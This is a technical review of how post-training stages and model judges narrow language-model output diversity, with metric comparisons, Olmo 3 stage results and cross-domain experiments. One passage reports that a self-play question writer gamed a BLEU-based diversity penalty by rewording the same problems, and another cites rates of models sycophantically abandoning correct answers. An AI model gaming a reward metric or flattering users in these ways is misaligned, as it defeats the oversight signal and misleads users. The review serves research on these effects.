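The metrics used in most studies of judged training could also miss the change. A set of varied statements can look as diverse on EAD and self-BLEU as a set that also includes questions. Embedding distance may hardly change when passive sentences disappear, because "The plan was rejected by the committee" means much the same as "The committee rejected the plan." The parse-tree distance of Guo and colleagues would probably change, but it would not show which constructions had disappeared.

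### Richness and evenness

Liu's sampling settings penalised repeated words, which may have contributed to the rise in different words per 100 even as the model lost variety. But Srivastava found a similar rise in GPT-2 without such a penalty. In his run at a temperature of 1, the share of different words in 100-word stretches rose from 0.75 to 0.84 while the total vocabulary shrank by 43 percent. The word "the" fell from 4.9 to 1.8 percent of the text. When common words recur less often, a short passage contains fewer repeats, even if the model no longer uses many rarer words.

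Two properties are moving in opposite directions here. Richness is the number of different words, and evenness is how equally the text uses them. Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable order $\alpha$, covers both. For words with shares $p_i$,

$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

At order 0 every word counts equally, so $2^{H_0}$ is the number of different words. As the order $\alpha$ approaches 1, $H_\alpha$ approaches Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$. Order 2 gives $-\log_2\sum_i p_i^2$, which depends on the chance that two randomly drawn words match. At infinite order only the most common word matters. For any order, $2^{H_\alpha}$ is an effective number of different words, on the same scale as the Vendi Score.

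The choice of order can change which of two models scores as more diverse. Suppose one model, asked to name a musical instrument, replies "piano" half the time and names each of ten other instruments 5 percent of the time. Another names only five instruments, each 20 percent of the time.

| Order | Effective number, mostly piano | Effective number, five equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 5 |
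| 1 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Infinite | 2 | 5 |

The model that favours the piano is more diverse at orders 0 and 1 and less diverse at order 2 and above. Embedding metrics can conflict in the same way. If an encoder treated all instruments as completely unrelated, the Vendi Score of a large sample would equal the order-1 value, which is higher for the model that favours the piano (6.3 against 5). Mean embedding distance would be the chance that two answers differ, an order-2 quantity, which is lower for that model (0.73 against 0.80).

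Srivastava's self-trained GPT-2 showed a similar reversal. In samples of 13,000 words at a training temperature of 1, the number of distinct words fell by 24 percent, but order-2 entropy rose by 0.91 bits, so the effective number of words at that order rose by 88 percent. The increase came from the most common words. When Srivastava left out the top 50, entropy fell at all four orders. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the later model used more distinct words than the original, so a small test would have missed the loss.

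Perplexity nearly quadrupled in these runs, but distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU all changed by less than 0.03, with no consistent direction across repetitions. The entropy profile is more informative, but it does not measure quality either. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on human text also reduced richness and made the most common word less dominant, even though the model's predictions of human text improved. Srivastava recommends reporting the profile at several orders for a stated text length, along with a separate measure of quality.

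### Failed outputs counted as variety

A broken model can look diverse if the quality of its output isn't measured. In Liu and Han's experiments with separate seeds, Granite-3.3-2B produced jumbled words in the second round and strings of brackets and punctuation in the third. Its share of distinct 4-grams stayed near 1 because no two samples were alike. Two Qwen models degraded similarly, but more slowly.

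Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only outputs that meet a quality standard. They rewrote 108 competition problems as open-ended tasks that specify the input to a program but not what the program should compute, and drew 32 programs per task from each model. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns a result on every test input. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same results throughout. The effective semantic diversity of $K$ programs is then

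$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\text{number of valid programs with different meanings}}{K}.$$

A model that writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all with different meanings, scores 0.25 (8/32). A model that writes 28 valid programs out of 32, with 14 different meanings among them, scores 0.44 (14/32). The second model repeats itself more, but it gives a user who asks for 32 programs more usable variety.

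Shypula and colleagues found this trade-off when they compared SFT models with preference-tuned models (those trained further with DPO or reinforcement learning) in the Llama and Tülu families. On programming tasks, the preference-tuned models had lower embedding, lexical and syntactic diversity but higher effective semantic diversity. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the gain, since the difference between DPO and SFT was not statistically significant. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models. Preference tuning thus made working programs more repetitive, but so much more common that each batch contained more distinct ones.

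The effective score suits a user with a fixed number of attempts. But finding out whether training has made good answers more alike requires comparing those answers with one another, as Wu and colleagues did in their rejection-sampling loops.

Shypula and colleagues also use a pairwise version of the score to compare sets of different sizes. This version counts a working program and a failing one as fully different. Sixteen copies of one working program plus sixteen failures would therefore score 0.52 on the pairwise version but only 0.03 on the simple count.

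For 100 creative writing prompts there were no tests to run, so a language model rated both quality $V$ (from 0 to 1) and similarity. The distance between two stories was

$$d(g,g')=V(g)\,V(g')\,\big(1-\mathrm{Sim}(g,g')\big).$$

Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models on this measure, too, although their stories were more alike when quality was left out. Higher ratings alone can raise the score enough to cause this. Two stories each rated 0.5, with a similarity of 0.4, have a distance of 0.15, while two each rated 0.8, with a similarity of 0.6, have a distance of 0.26. If the rating model gives higher ratings to the style that preference tuning teaches, the score will overstate the variety of preference-tuned models. The results for programs don't have this weakness.

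### New wording for the same problem

Valid outputs can differ in wording and still repeat the same substance. "A farm has 10 chickens and rabbits with 28 legs in total" and "A car park holds 10 motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels in total" share few phrases, but both lead to the equations $x+y=10$ and $2x+4y=28$, so a model that trains on both practises the same skill twice.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in self-play training for mathematics, where one copy of a model writes questions and another learns to solve them. The question writer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree on an answer, and the solver trains on the majority answer. Neither step uses a judge's preferences. R-Zero, an existing version of the method, also groups the questions in each batch by shared wording, measured by BLEU, and penalises each question in proportion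 to the size of its group.

As R-Zero training continued, this penalty fell, but Li and colleagues found that the questions became more repetitive, both within a round and compared with earlier rounds. The question writer had learned to avoid the penalty by changing the wording. Any diversity metric used as a training reward has this weakness, because the model can improve its score without making its output more diverse.

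To compare the skills underlying the questions, Li and colleagues had a coding model translate each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, then measured the similarity of the programs' embeddings. They used this measure in the reward, kept a record of past questions, and penalised new ones that resembled them. They also mixed some old questions into the solver's training. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks reached 50.7 percent after three rounds and 52.6 percent after five, compared with 49.1 percent for R-Zero, which usually stopped improving after three rounds. These results measure accuracy and reflect several changes made together, so they do not establish how well the program embeddings capture skills.

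### What each metric can miss

| Metric | Responds to | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct, EAD, self-BLEU | Repeated words and phrases | Lost constructions, repeated ideas in new words, and incoherence |
| Different words per 100 | Repetition within a short passage | A shrinking total vocabulary |
| Number of different outputs | Exact duplicates | Outputs that grow more alike without being identical; in the loop of Briesch and colleagues, this count held steady until about generation 10, well after edit distance had begun to fall |
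| Rényi entropy of low order | Loss of rare words or answers | Growing dominance of the most common ones |
| Rényi entropy of high order | Dominance of the most common words or answers | Loss of rare ones |
| Mean embedding distance, Vendi Score | Differences in topic and content | Lost syntax, and whether the outputs are any good |
| Parse-tree distance | Variety of sentence structure | Which constructions disappeared, and any change in meaning |
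| Pass@k | Whether any attempt is correct | Whether the correct attempts differ |
| Effective semantic diversity | Number of different valid outputs | Valid outputs growing more alike while their number rises |
| Similarity of solution programs | Repeated methods of solution | Differences lost in translation to code, and anything that code can't express |

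## Olmo 3: diversity after each training stage on fifteen tasks

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity after every post-training stage of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published the training data and a saved checkpoint of the model from each stage, so the researchers could relate each loss of diversity to the data used just before it. Many other studies compare a model before and after a single training stage, which makes it hard to tell whether that stage would have the same effect in another pipeline.

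Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks covering summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and conversations, some of them on contested topics. Each task had between 164 and 817 prompts, and each checkpoint wrote 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They computed EAD, embedding distance, NLI diversity and the Vendi Score for each prompt, then averaged each measure over the prompts. They did not measure cross-prompt diversity.

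### Three training lines

The checkpoints belong to three model lines that share one base model. Think models write long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 2.3 million examples with reasoning, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Starts from Think after SFT; about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from more sources, including three GPT models |
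| DPO | About 200,000 pairs, all built without a judge | About 260,000 pairs: 125,000 built without a judge, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 from longer conversations |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | About 172,000 prompts |

The developers built pairs without a judge by having a large model, Qwen3 32B, write every chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, write every rejected response. They assumed that the large model's answer was better. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, explain that they used this method for Think because their usual method, which relies on a model judge, needs a varied pool of models, and few open reasoning models were available. For the judged half of the Instruct data, GPT-4.1 selected chosen and rejected responses from a pool of 23 open models, according to Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement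 Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*.

Other stages also used judges. Some of Think's SFT data went through automatic checks, such as tests written by GPT-4.1 that Python solutions had to pass. Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen3 32B scored the answers to general chat prompts in reinforcement learning, although Karouzos and colleagues describe the rewards at this stage as verifiable. These prompts made up 20 percent of the reinforcement learning data for Think and 29 percent for Instruct. Both lines therefore used model judges, but only Instruct used one for DPO.

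### Losses at each stage

Averaged over the 15 tasks, Think lost 62 percent of the base model's embedding distance at SFT and another 4 percentage points at DPO, then regained 4 points in reinforcement learning. Instruct was 38 percent below the base model after SFT and lost another 23 points at DPO and 5 in reinforcement learning. Think ended with 38 percent of the base model's distance and Instruct with 34 percent, while the RL-Zero models kept 93 percent on average.

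The table gives embedding distances for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Base | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: final | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
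| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Predicting what code does (CRUXEval) | 0.239 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.218 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| Instructions about format (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.196 | 0.172 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

The 38 percent figure for Instruct is the share of the base model's diversity left in the Think checkpoint, from which Instruct's SFT began. This SFT raised the share to 62 percent, so SFT can restore diversity as well as remove it.

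Karouzos and colleagues think the difference comes from the number of teachers, since two related models wrote Think's examples and Instruct's came from more sources. But no run changed only the number of teachers. The Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions, and retraining a narrowed model may itself have effects, as the researchers acknowledge. It seems unlikely that Think narrowed merely because it saw a single answer to each question, since its training data contained up to 16 different answers to many mathematics and programming questions.

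Other models also lose diversity at SFT. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report narrower output after SFT in several model families. They suggest this happens because the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets some of what it learned before. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found a large loss at the reinforcement learning stage.

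An earlier stage-by-stage study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024), distinguished the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from that of its complete outputs and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite it for the view that the reward stage causes the loss in creative tasks. Olmo 3 does not fit that view, since Think lost 56 percent of the base distance on story prompts at SFT and 7 percent in the two later stages combined. Which stage reduces diversity most seems to depend on the data and on how much diversity remains after earlier stages.

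Sampling settings explain little of the drop. Switching the base model from its recommended settings to the study's reduced its embedding distance by 11 percent on average. But Karouzos and colleagues compared settings only on the base model, so the trained models might recover some variety at a higher temperature. Larger models might also lose a different amount of diversity.

### Why DPO removed little from Think

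Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had already concentrated its probability on a few similar answers, so both responses in a DPO pair were close to those answers and produced only a small gradient. This explanation fits a self-rewarding loop better, since there the model writes its own pairs. A large and a very small Qwen model wrote Olmo 3's pairs, and their answers don't become more alike when Think's do.

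A more basic reason is that a narrow model has little variety left to lose. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and DPO multiplies the odds of the most common kind by 4. The probabilities become 86, 11 and 4 percent, and the chance that two answers are of different kinds falls by 29 percentage points, from 54 to 25 percent. If the model starts at 96, 3 and 1 percent, the same change in odds lowers this chance by only 6 points, from 8 to 2 percent.

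This can't be the whole explanation. DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity Think had left and more than a third of what Instruct had left. In the example, the narrow model loses the larger fraction. The preference pairs may sometimes have favoured answers that Think rarely gave. If DPO instead multiplied the odds of the 3 percent answer by 4, the chance that two answers are of different kinds would rise from 8 to 21 percent. Think's embedding distance increased slightly during DPO on three mathematics and programming tasks.

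The way Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity may also matter. Think's DPO pairs contain long reasoning, but the researchers deleted the reasoning from the model's output before computing any metric. DPO may have changed the reasoning more than the final answers.

Reinforcement learning increased diversity in Think and reduced it in Instruct. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of answers and favours those that score above the group's average. Olmo 3's version has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this let Think recover kinds of answer that earlier stages had suppressed. But Instruct was also trained without the penalty, and its embedding distance on GSM8K fell from 0.141 to 0.078, a drop equal to 37 percent of the base model's distance.

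### More varied words, more similar meanings

The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. But EAD, which measures diversity of wording, was higher in the final Think model than in the base model on 10 of the 15 tasks. It was lower on the other five, including GSM8K and two programming tasks.

The metrics diverge most on stories. Between the base model and Think, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. In Guo and colleagues' self-training loops, the wording became less varied instead, so neither kind of metric can replace the other.

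Part of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each story. EAD counts n-grams over all 16 stories together, so one story that repeats a sentence many times lowers the score, just as many stories sharing that sentence would. Base models can repeat themselves this way at low temperatures, so the rise from 0.23 to 0.80 doesn't prove that the stories share fewer phrases with one another. The rise could also reflect better writing, and GPT-4.1 mini preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97 percent of comparisons.

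NLI diversity changed less. On contested topics it fell from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct. So Think's answers to the same question still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, even though their embeddings had moved close together. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected a range of viewpoints or inconsistency.

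They also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to see whether the reasoning restricted the answers. They report that this restored no diversity on any task and conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's parameters. Their figures agree for most tasks but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose on both news datasets, from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167.

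The summaries also became much worse. On Reddit posts, the share that GPT-4.1 mini preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38 to 13 percent. The extra variety may therefore be mostly poor summaries, but the claim that reasoning makes no difference is still too strong.

### Errors removed and correct answers lost

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed embedding distance both among all 16 answers and among the correct ones alone. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column gives the fall in distance among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

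| Task | Base: all | Base: correct | Instruct: all | Instruct: correct | Fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
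| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues themselves put the share at 83 percent for IFEval, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for MBPP and under 10 percent for HumanEval. Both sets of figures indicate that narrowing among correct answers accounts for most of the loss on IFEval, and removed errors for most of it on HumanEval. They differ on MBPP, so it is unclear which effect is larger there.

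The HumanEval result is also unreliable. The study reports the base model's accuracy on this task as 1.6 percent in one table and 18 percent in another. At either rate, few problems have the two correct answers needed to compute a distance, and those are probably the easiest ones. HumanEval, IFEval and both MATH sets also overlap noticeably with Olmo 3's post-training data, and memorised solutions would make correct answers more alike.

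Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct MBPP programs. The average difference between programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. Contrary to the claim in the study's abstract, Think did not keep more variety among correct answers than Instruct by this measure or by embedding distance on GSM8K. On both MATH sets and MBPP, Think's lead in embedding distance is less than 0.01.

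The losses affect majority voting, in which a program samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. With 16 samples on GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think was already about 93 percent accurate, so it could not have gained much anyway.

Comparing models with equal accuracy is fairer. On MATH algebra, RL-Zero trained on mathematics and Think without reasoning both solved about 49 percent of problems with one attempt. Voting across several attempts raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. RL-Zero's correct solutions were also twice as far apart as Think's. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety among correct answers determines how much voting helps.

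The link must be indirect, because all correct solutions to a problem count as votes for the same final answer. At a given accuracy, the result of the vote depends on how the errors are spread. If a model is right in 49 percent of attempts and its mistakes are spread over many answers, the right answer usually wins. If it makes the same mistake in the other 51 percent, the right answer loses about half the time. A model with varied solutions may also make varied mistakes, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

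On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (88 percent versus 81 percent), but Instruct solved more with 16 attempts (98 percent versus 96 percent).

### Rewards without SFT or DPO

The four main RL-Zero models were rewarded for different things. The table shows how much of the base model's average embedding distance each one kept.

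| Reward | All 15 tasks | Without CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions | 99% | 93% |
| Mathematics | 95% | 95% |
| Programming | 88% | 89% |
| General mix | 87% | 87% |

Karouzos and colleagues rank format rewards first for diversity, then mathematics, then programming. They argue that pass-or-fail tests on code leave fewer acceptable solutions. Mathematics would rank first without CRUXEval, where the distance for the model trained on format instructions roughly doubled, from 0.239 to 0.491.

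Programming's low rank is also uncertain. On the eight tasks outside mathematics, factual questions and code, the first version kept 85 percent of the base distance, while a later version trained for more steps on programming kept 94 percent. If programming rewards steadily removed variety, more training should have lowered the figure. With only one or two models for each kind of reward, chance differences between runs could produce such a ranking. The general mix would be the most relevant to model judges if a model judge scored its answers, but Karouzos and colleagues do not say what scored them.

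RL-Zero models kept much of their diversity partly because training changed them less. Their stories won only roughly half of the quality comparisons with the base model's, and their accuracy on GSM8K was only 50 to 61 percent. The average of 93 percent is therefore not a general estimate of how much diversity reinforcement learning preserves in a model that improves substantially.

Across all 13 checkpoints, a model with low diversity on one task tended to have low diversity on the others. Much of this pattern could come from the gap between models with and without SFT. There are also exceptions. For example, after SFT, Instruct kept over 90 percent of the base model's distance on TruthfulQA but only 35 percent on contested topics. Olmo 3's training data also include many of these kinds of task, so the pattern doesn't establish that loss of diversity spreads to tasks no judge has scored.

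### Separating the judge from the data

DPO reduced diversity far more in Instruct than in Think, and only Instruct had pairs judged by GPT-4.1. But the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because Instruct had more diversity to lose before DPO, about half of its pairs involved no judge, and its pairs contained no reasoning.

Blank and colleagues came closer to a suitable test, though for a different behaviour. They trained one copy of Instruct's 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint on the judged pairs and another on the unjudged pairs, then measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate was 12 percent after SFT, 32 percent after DPO on all the data and 35 percent after DPO on the unjudged pairs alone. Training on the judged pairs alone raised the rate by less than half as much as training on all the data.

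The two halves of the data therefore clearly affect at least one behaviour differently. Sampling 16 answers per prompt from each of these models would show which half removes more diversity. But a difference could come from the answers rather than the judge, because 23 models supplied the answers in the judged pairs and only two supplied those in the other pairs.

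## Whether the narrowing reaches tasks the judge never scored

The Olmo 3 results do not show whether training with a judge in one domain makes a model's answers less diverse in another. This matters to anyone who trains a general model with a judge for a single purpose, because people will still use the model for other tasks.

### How far the loss could spread

Suppose a model judge compares only answers to cooking questions and nearly always prefers numbered lists. A model trained on the preferred answers might lose variety only in its cooking answers. The loss might also extend to similar prompts, such as gardening questions, where a numbered list is just as natural, or to every prompt, even requests for love poems.

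Any of these could happen because the same parameters produce every answer. If a small training step of size $\eta$ raises the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the log-probability of answer $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The product is close to zero if the two answers depend on different parameters, and large if they depend on the same ones in the same way. A list of steps for pruning roses probably has more in common with a list of steps for roasting a chicken than a poem does, so a preference for lists learned from cooking questions should spread to gardening answers more easily than to love poems.

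For diversity to fall on every prompt, training would have to change something that affects all answers. It might, for example, make the model more certain of whichever token it already favours. If training multiplied all the raw token scores by 1.67, the effect would be the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6. Answers to the same prompt would then vary less on every task, but answers to different prompts would not need to share a style.

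### An experiment that would separate the possibilities

Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one SFT model. The first would train on answers to cooking questions that a model judge had selected. The second would train on the same number of answers picked at random from the same candidates, as in the control Lambert recommends. With DPO, they would assign the control's chosen and rejected labels at random. They would then sample the original model and both copies on cooking questions and on domains not used in this fine-tuning. The embedding distances in this table are invented to show how to read the result.

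| Test prompts | Starting model | Trained on random picks | Trained on the judge's picks | Loss from training itself | Loss from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gardening | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Love poems | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With these numbers, the judge would have reduced diversity on gardening about half as much as on the tasks it scored, and hardly at all on poems. Without the control, researchers would blame the judge for all of the 0.04 loss in diversity on poems, when most of it came from fine-tuning on the model's own text.

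The experiment would need several training runs of each kind, because chance differences between runs could easily exceed 0.01. Researchers would also have to check answer quality. Repeating the experiment with people judging the same cooking answers would show whether a model judge's effect spreads further than that of human judges.

Two existing experiments cover parts of this design, one with an automatic checker as the judge and the other with human labels.

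### From solved to unsolved mathematics questions

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with reinforcement learning on two sets of math questions, 7,500 from the MATH dataset and 3,840 from a harder collection. An automatic checker gave each answer a reward of 1 if the final result was correct and 0 otherwise.

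As in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, an answer is reinforced only if it scores above its group's average. Until the model solves a question, all its answers to that question score 0, so the reward favours none of them. The only other term in the training objective is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. So if answers to an unsolved question become less varied, training on other questions is the likely cause.

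Song, Kempe and Munos measured this by counting the different final answers the model had given to each question since the start of training, then drawing the same number of answers from the untrained starting model. On questions that remained unsolved, the model in training had given fewer different answers than the starting model. Their chart of this comparison gives no exact values, but they report that the starting model gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with many samples.

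Part of the gap could arise because the two models left different questions unsolved. Harder questions tend to attract more kinds of wrong answer. The trained model gave an average of 4.8 different answers per batch of eight on unsolved questions and 2.3 on solved ones. If its unsolved set included more of the easier questions, its average would be lower even if the narrowing had not spread.

The number of questions solved avoids this problem. If training on one question had no effect on others, the model in training and the starting model would solve equally many on average, because the reward changes nothing on a question until the model first answers it correctly. But the model in training solved questions faster at first and later fell behind the starting model. Training on some questions therefore made others easier to solve early on and harder later.

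Narrowing that spreads to tasks the judge never scored can produce such a deficit. Suppose the starting model gets a hard question right once in 100 attempts. It then has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one correct answer in 512 attempts. If training on other questions lowers the rate to once in 1,000, the chance falls to 40 percent.

All of these questions were mathematical and in the training set, so the result shows that the narrowing spreads between questions but not whether it reaches other tasks. The researchers also tested the models on new competition problems, where Llama's pass@k was lower overall at the end of training than at an early stage, but those problems were mathematical too. For other tasks, the only evidence is weak and comes from Olmo 3, where the model rewarded only for mathematics kept 95 percent of the base model's embedding distance across all fifteen tasks.

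### From Reddit posts to news articles

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured diversity in a domain for which the model had seen no preference labels. The researchers, who also studied Olmo 3, trained Llama-3.1-8B on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles at a temperature of 1.

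The study compared five ways of using the labels: DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO. Song, Kempe and Munos also used GRPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO combines imitation of the chosen response with a preference term. The table gives the diversity of the news summaries. Its last three columns show embedding distance when the earlier SFT stage used Reddit summaries, both kinds of summary, or news summaries.

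| Method | EAD, SFT on Reddit | Distance, SFT on Reddit | Distance, SFT on both | Distance, SFT on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| KTO | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| GRPO | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ORPO | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| PPO | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

When both training stages used only Reddit data, preference training reduced the distance between news summaries by 11 percent with KTO and by about half with DPO and PPO. No annotator had compared news summaries. This is the clearest evidence here that narrowing can reach a domain that annotators never judged, though both domains involve summarising.

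Variety may have fallen partly because the models wrote fewer poor summaries. A model judge preferred the SFT model's news summaries to the human-written ones in 36 percent of comparisons, versus 58 to 60 percent for DPO, GRPO and PPO. But GRPO did this well with a distance of 0.35, so better summaries did not require a distance as low as 0.24 or 0.21.

Earlier SFT on news did not prevent the narrowing there when DPO had a strong effect. After SFT on both domains, DPO raised the Reddit win rate from 61.6 to 87.7 percent and reduced the distance on news from 0.31 to 0.21. The last column shows no such loss after SFT on news alone, but DPO hardly changed that model even on Reddit posts, where its win rate rose only from 66.2 to 67.8 percent, so there was little effect that could have spread to news.

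Karouzos and colleagues did not report the diversity of the Reddit summaries, so it is unclear whether diversity fell as much on news as in the judged domain. They also had no control with random labels, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the annotators' choices and how much from further training on Reddit text.

In a second experiment, on style, the researchers trained models on preferences between answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on cooking questions. They report that the models often answered like engineers, for example by treating a roast as a problem of heat and fat. When they told the model judge to expect a cook's voice, the DPO model's win rate fell by 3.8 points. However, a model fine-tuned on the cooking forum lost 3.5 points under the same instruction, so the drop is not good evidence that an engineering style had spread.

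The model trained on news itself produced the least diverse summaries. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all of its chosen responses, and the original human-written summaries served as the rejected ones, so no judge compared them. Embedding distance was already 0.07 after SFT on the larger model's summaries and stayed there after DPO. About 10 percent of the DPO model's summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2 percent for the model trained on Reddit preferences. Training on one model's text in the same domain thus narrowed the output far more than training on human judgments from another domain.

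### Choosing at random

Picking a number at random is very different from the tasks developers usually judge. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models a set of options with stated probabilities and asked for one option per call. When GPT-4o had to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it chose A in all 200 calls. Asked to pick a number from one to five with equal probability, it gave the same number in 94.3 percent of calls. On each of the six tasks that called for more than one answer, a single answer made up over 94 percent of responses.

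These figures are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models vary. On the equal choice among five numbers, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 46 percent of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in at least 90 percent.

Jang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions to find out where the concentration comes from. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested probabilities and the observed shares. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 0.3 for a model that always chooses A in the 70–30 task. The table shows averages over five tasks.

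| Model | Base | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.24 | 0.44 |

OLMo-2 has a public checkpoint for each training stage. The distance rose from 0.24 to 0.32 with SFT, to 0.41 with DPO and to 0.44 with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Further training on text and code without instructions did not have this effect, since a coding version of the Qwen base model had a distance of 0.17. The change also doesn't require a judge, since Mistral's version, according to public descriptions, was trained with SFT but without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

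Few developers would deliberately train a model on such requests, so the concentration looks like a side effect of training on other tasks. That would favour the widest of the three possibilities. But post-training mixes many tasks, and Jang and colleagues do not report searching the data for similar requests, so the study can't show that narrowing in one judged domain caused the failure.

A model that fails to follow stated probabilities does not necessarily lack ideas, and could still write varied stories. GPT-4o got the proportions almost right when it wrote a list of 20 choices in one call. Four smaller models gave more varied answers to five open-ended survey questions, such as naming a main source of news, when the wording of the question changed from call to call. Rewording raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, which multiplies the effective number of different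 answers by about 2.7. Changing only spacing and punctuation raised the entropy by 0.01 nats.

### The chat format as a rival explanation

Post-trained models usually receive each request inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) propose that these markers trigger narrow output. If so, a model could give less varied answers on unrelated tasks because every request contains the same markers, even if a judge's preferences had not spread to those tasks.

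Five post-trained models answered the same requests with and without the chat template. Diversity was higher without it in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. Removing the template doubled the embedding distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to one set of short-story prompts, from 0.19 to 0.38. In tests on three of the models, replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones restored little variety. Plain "user:" and "assistant:" labels also left diversity well below that of a bare request.

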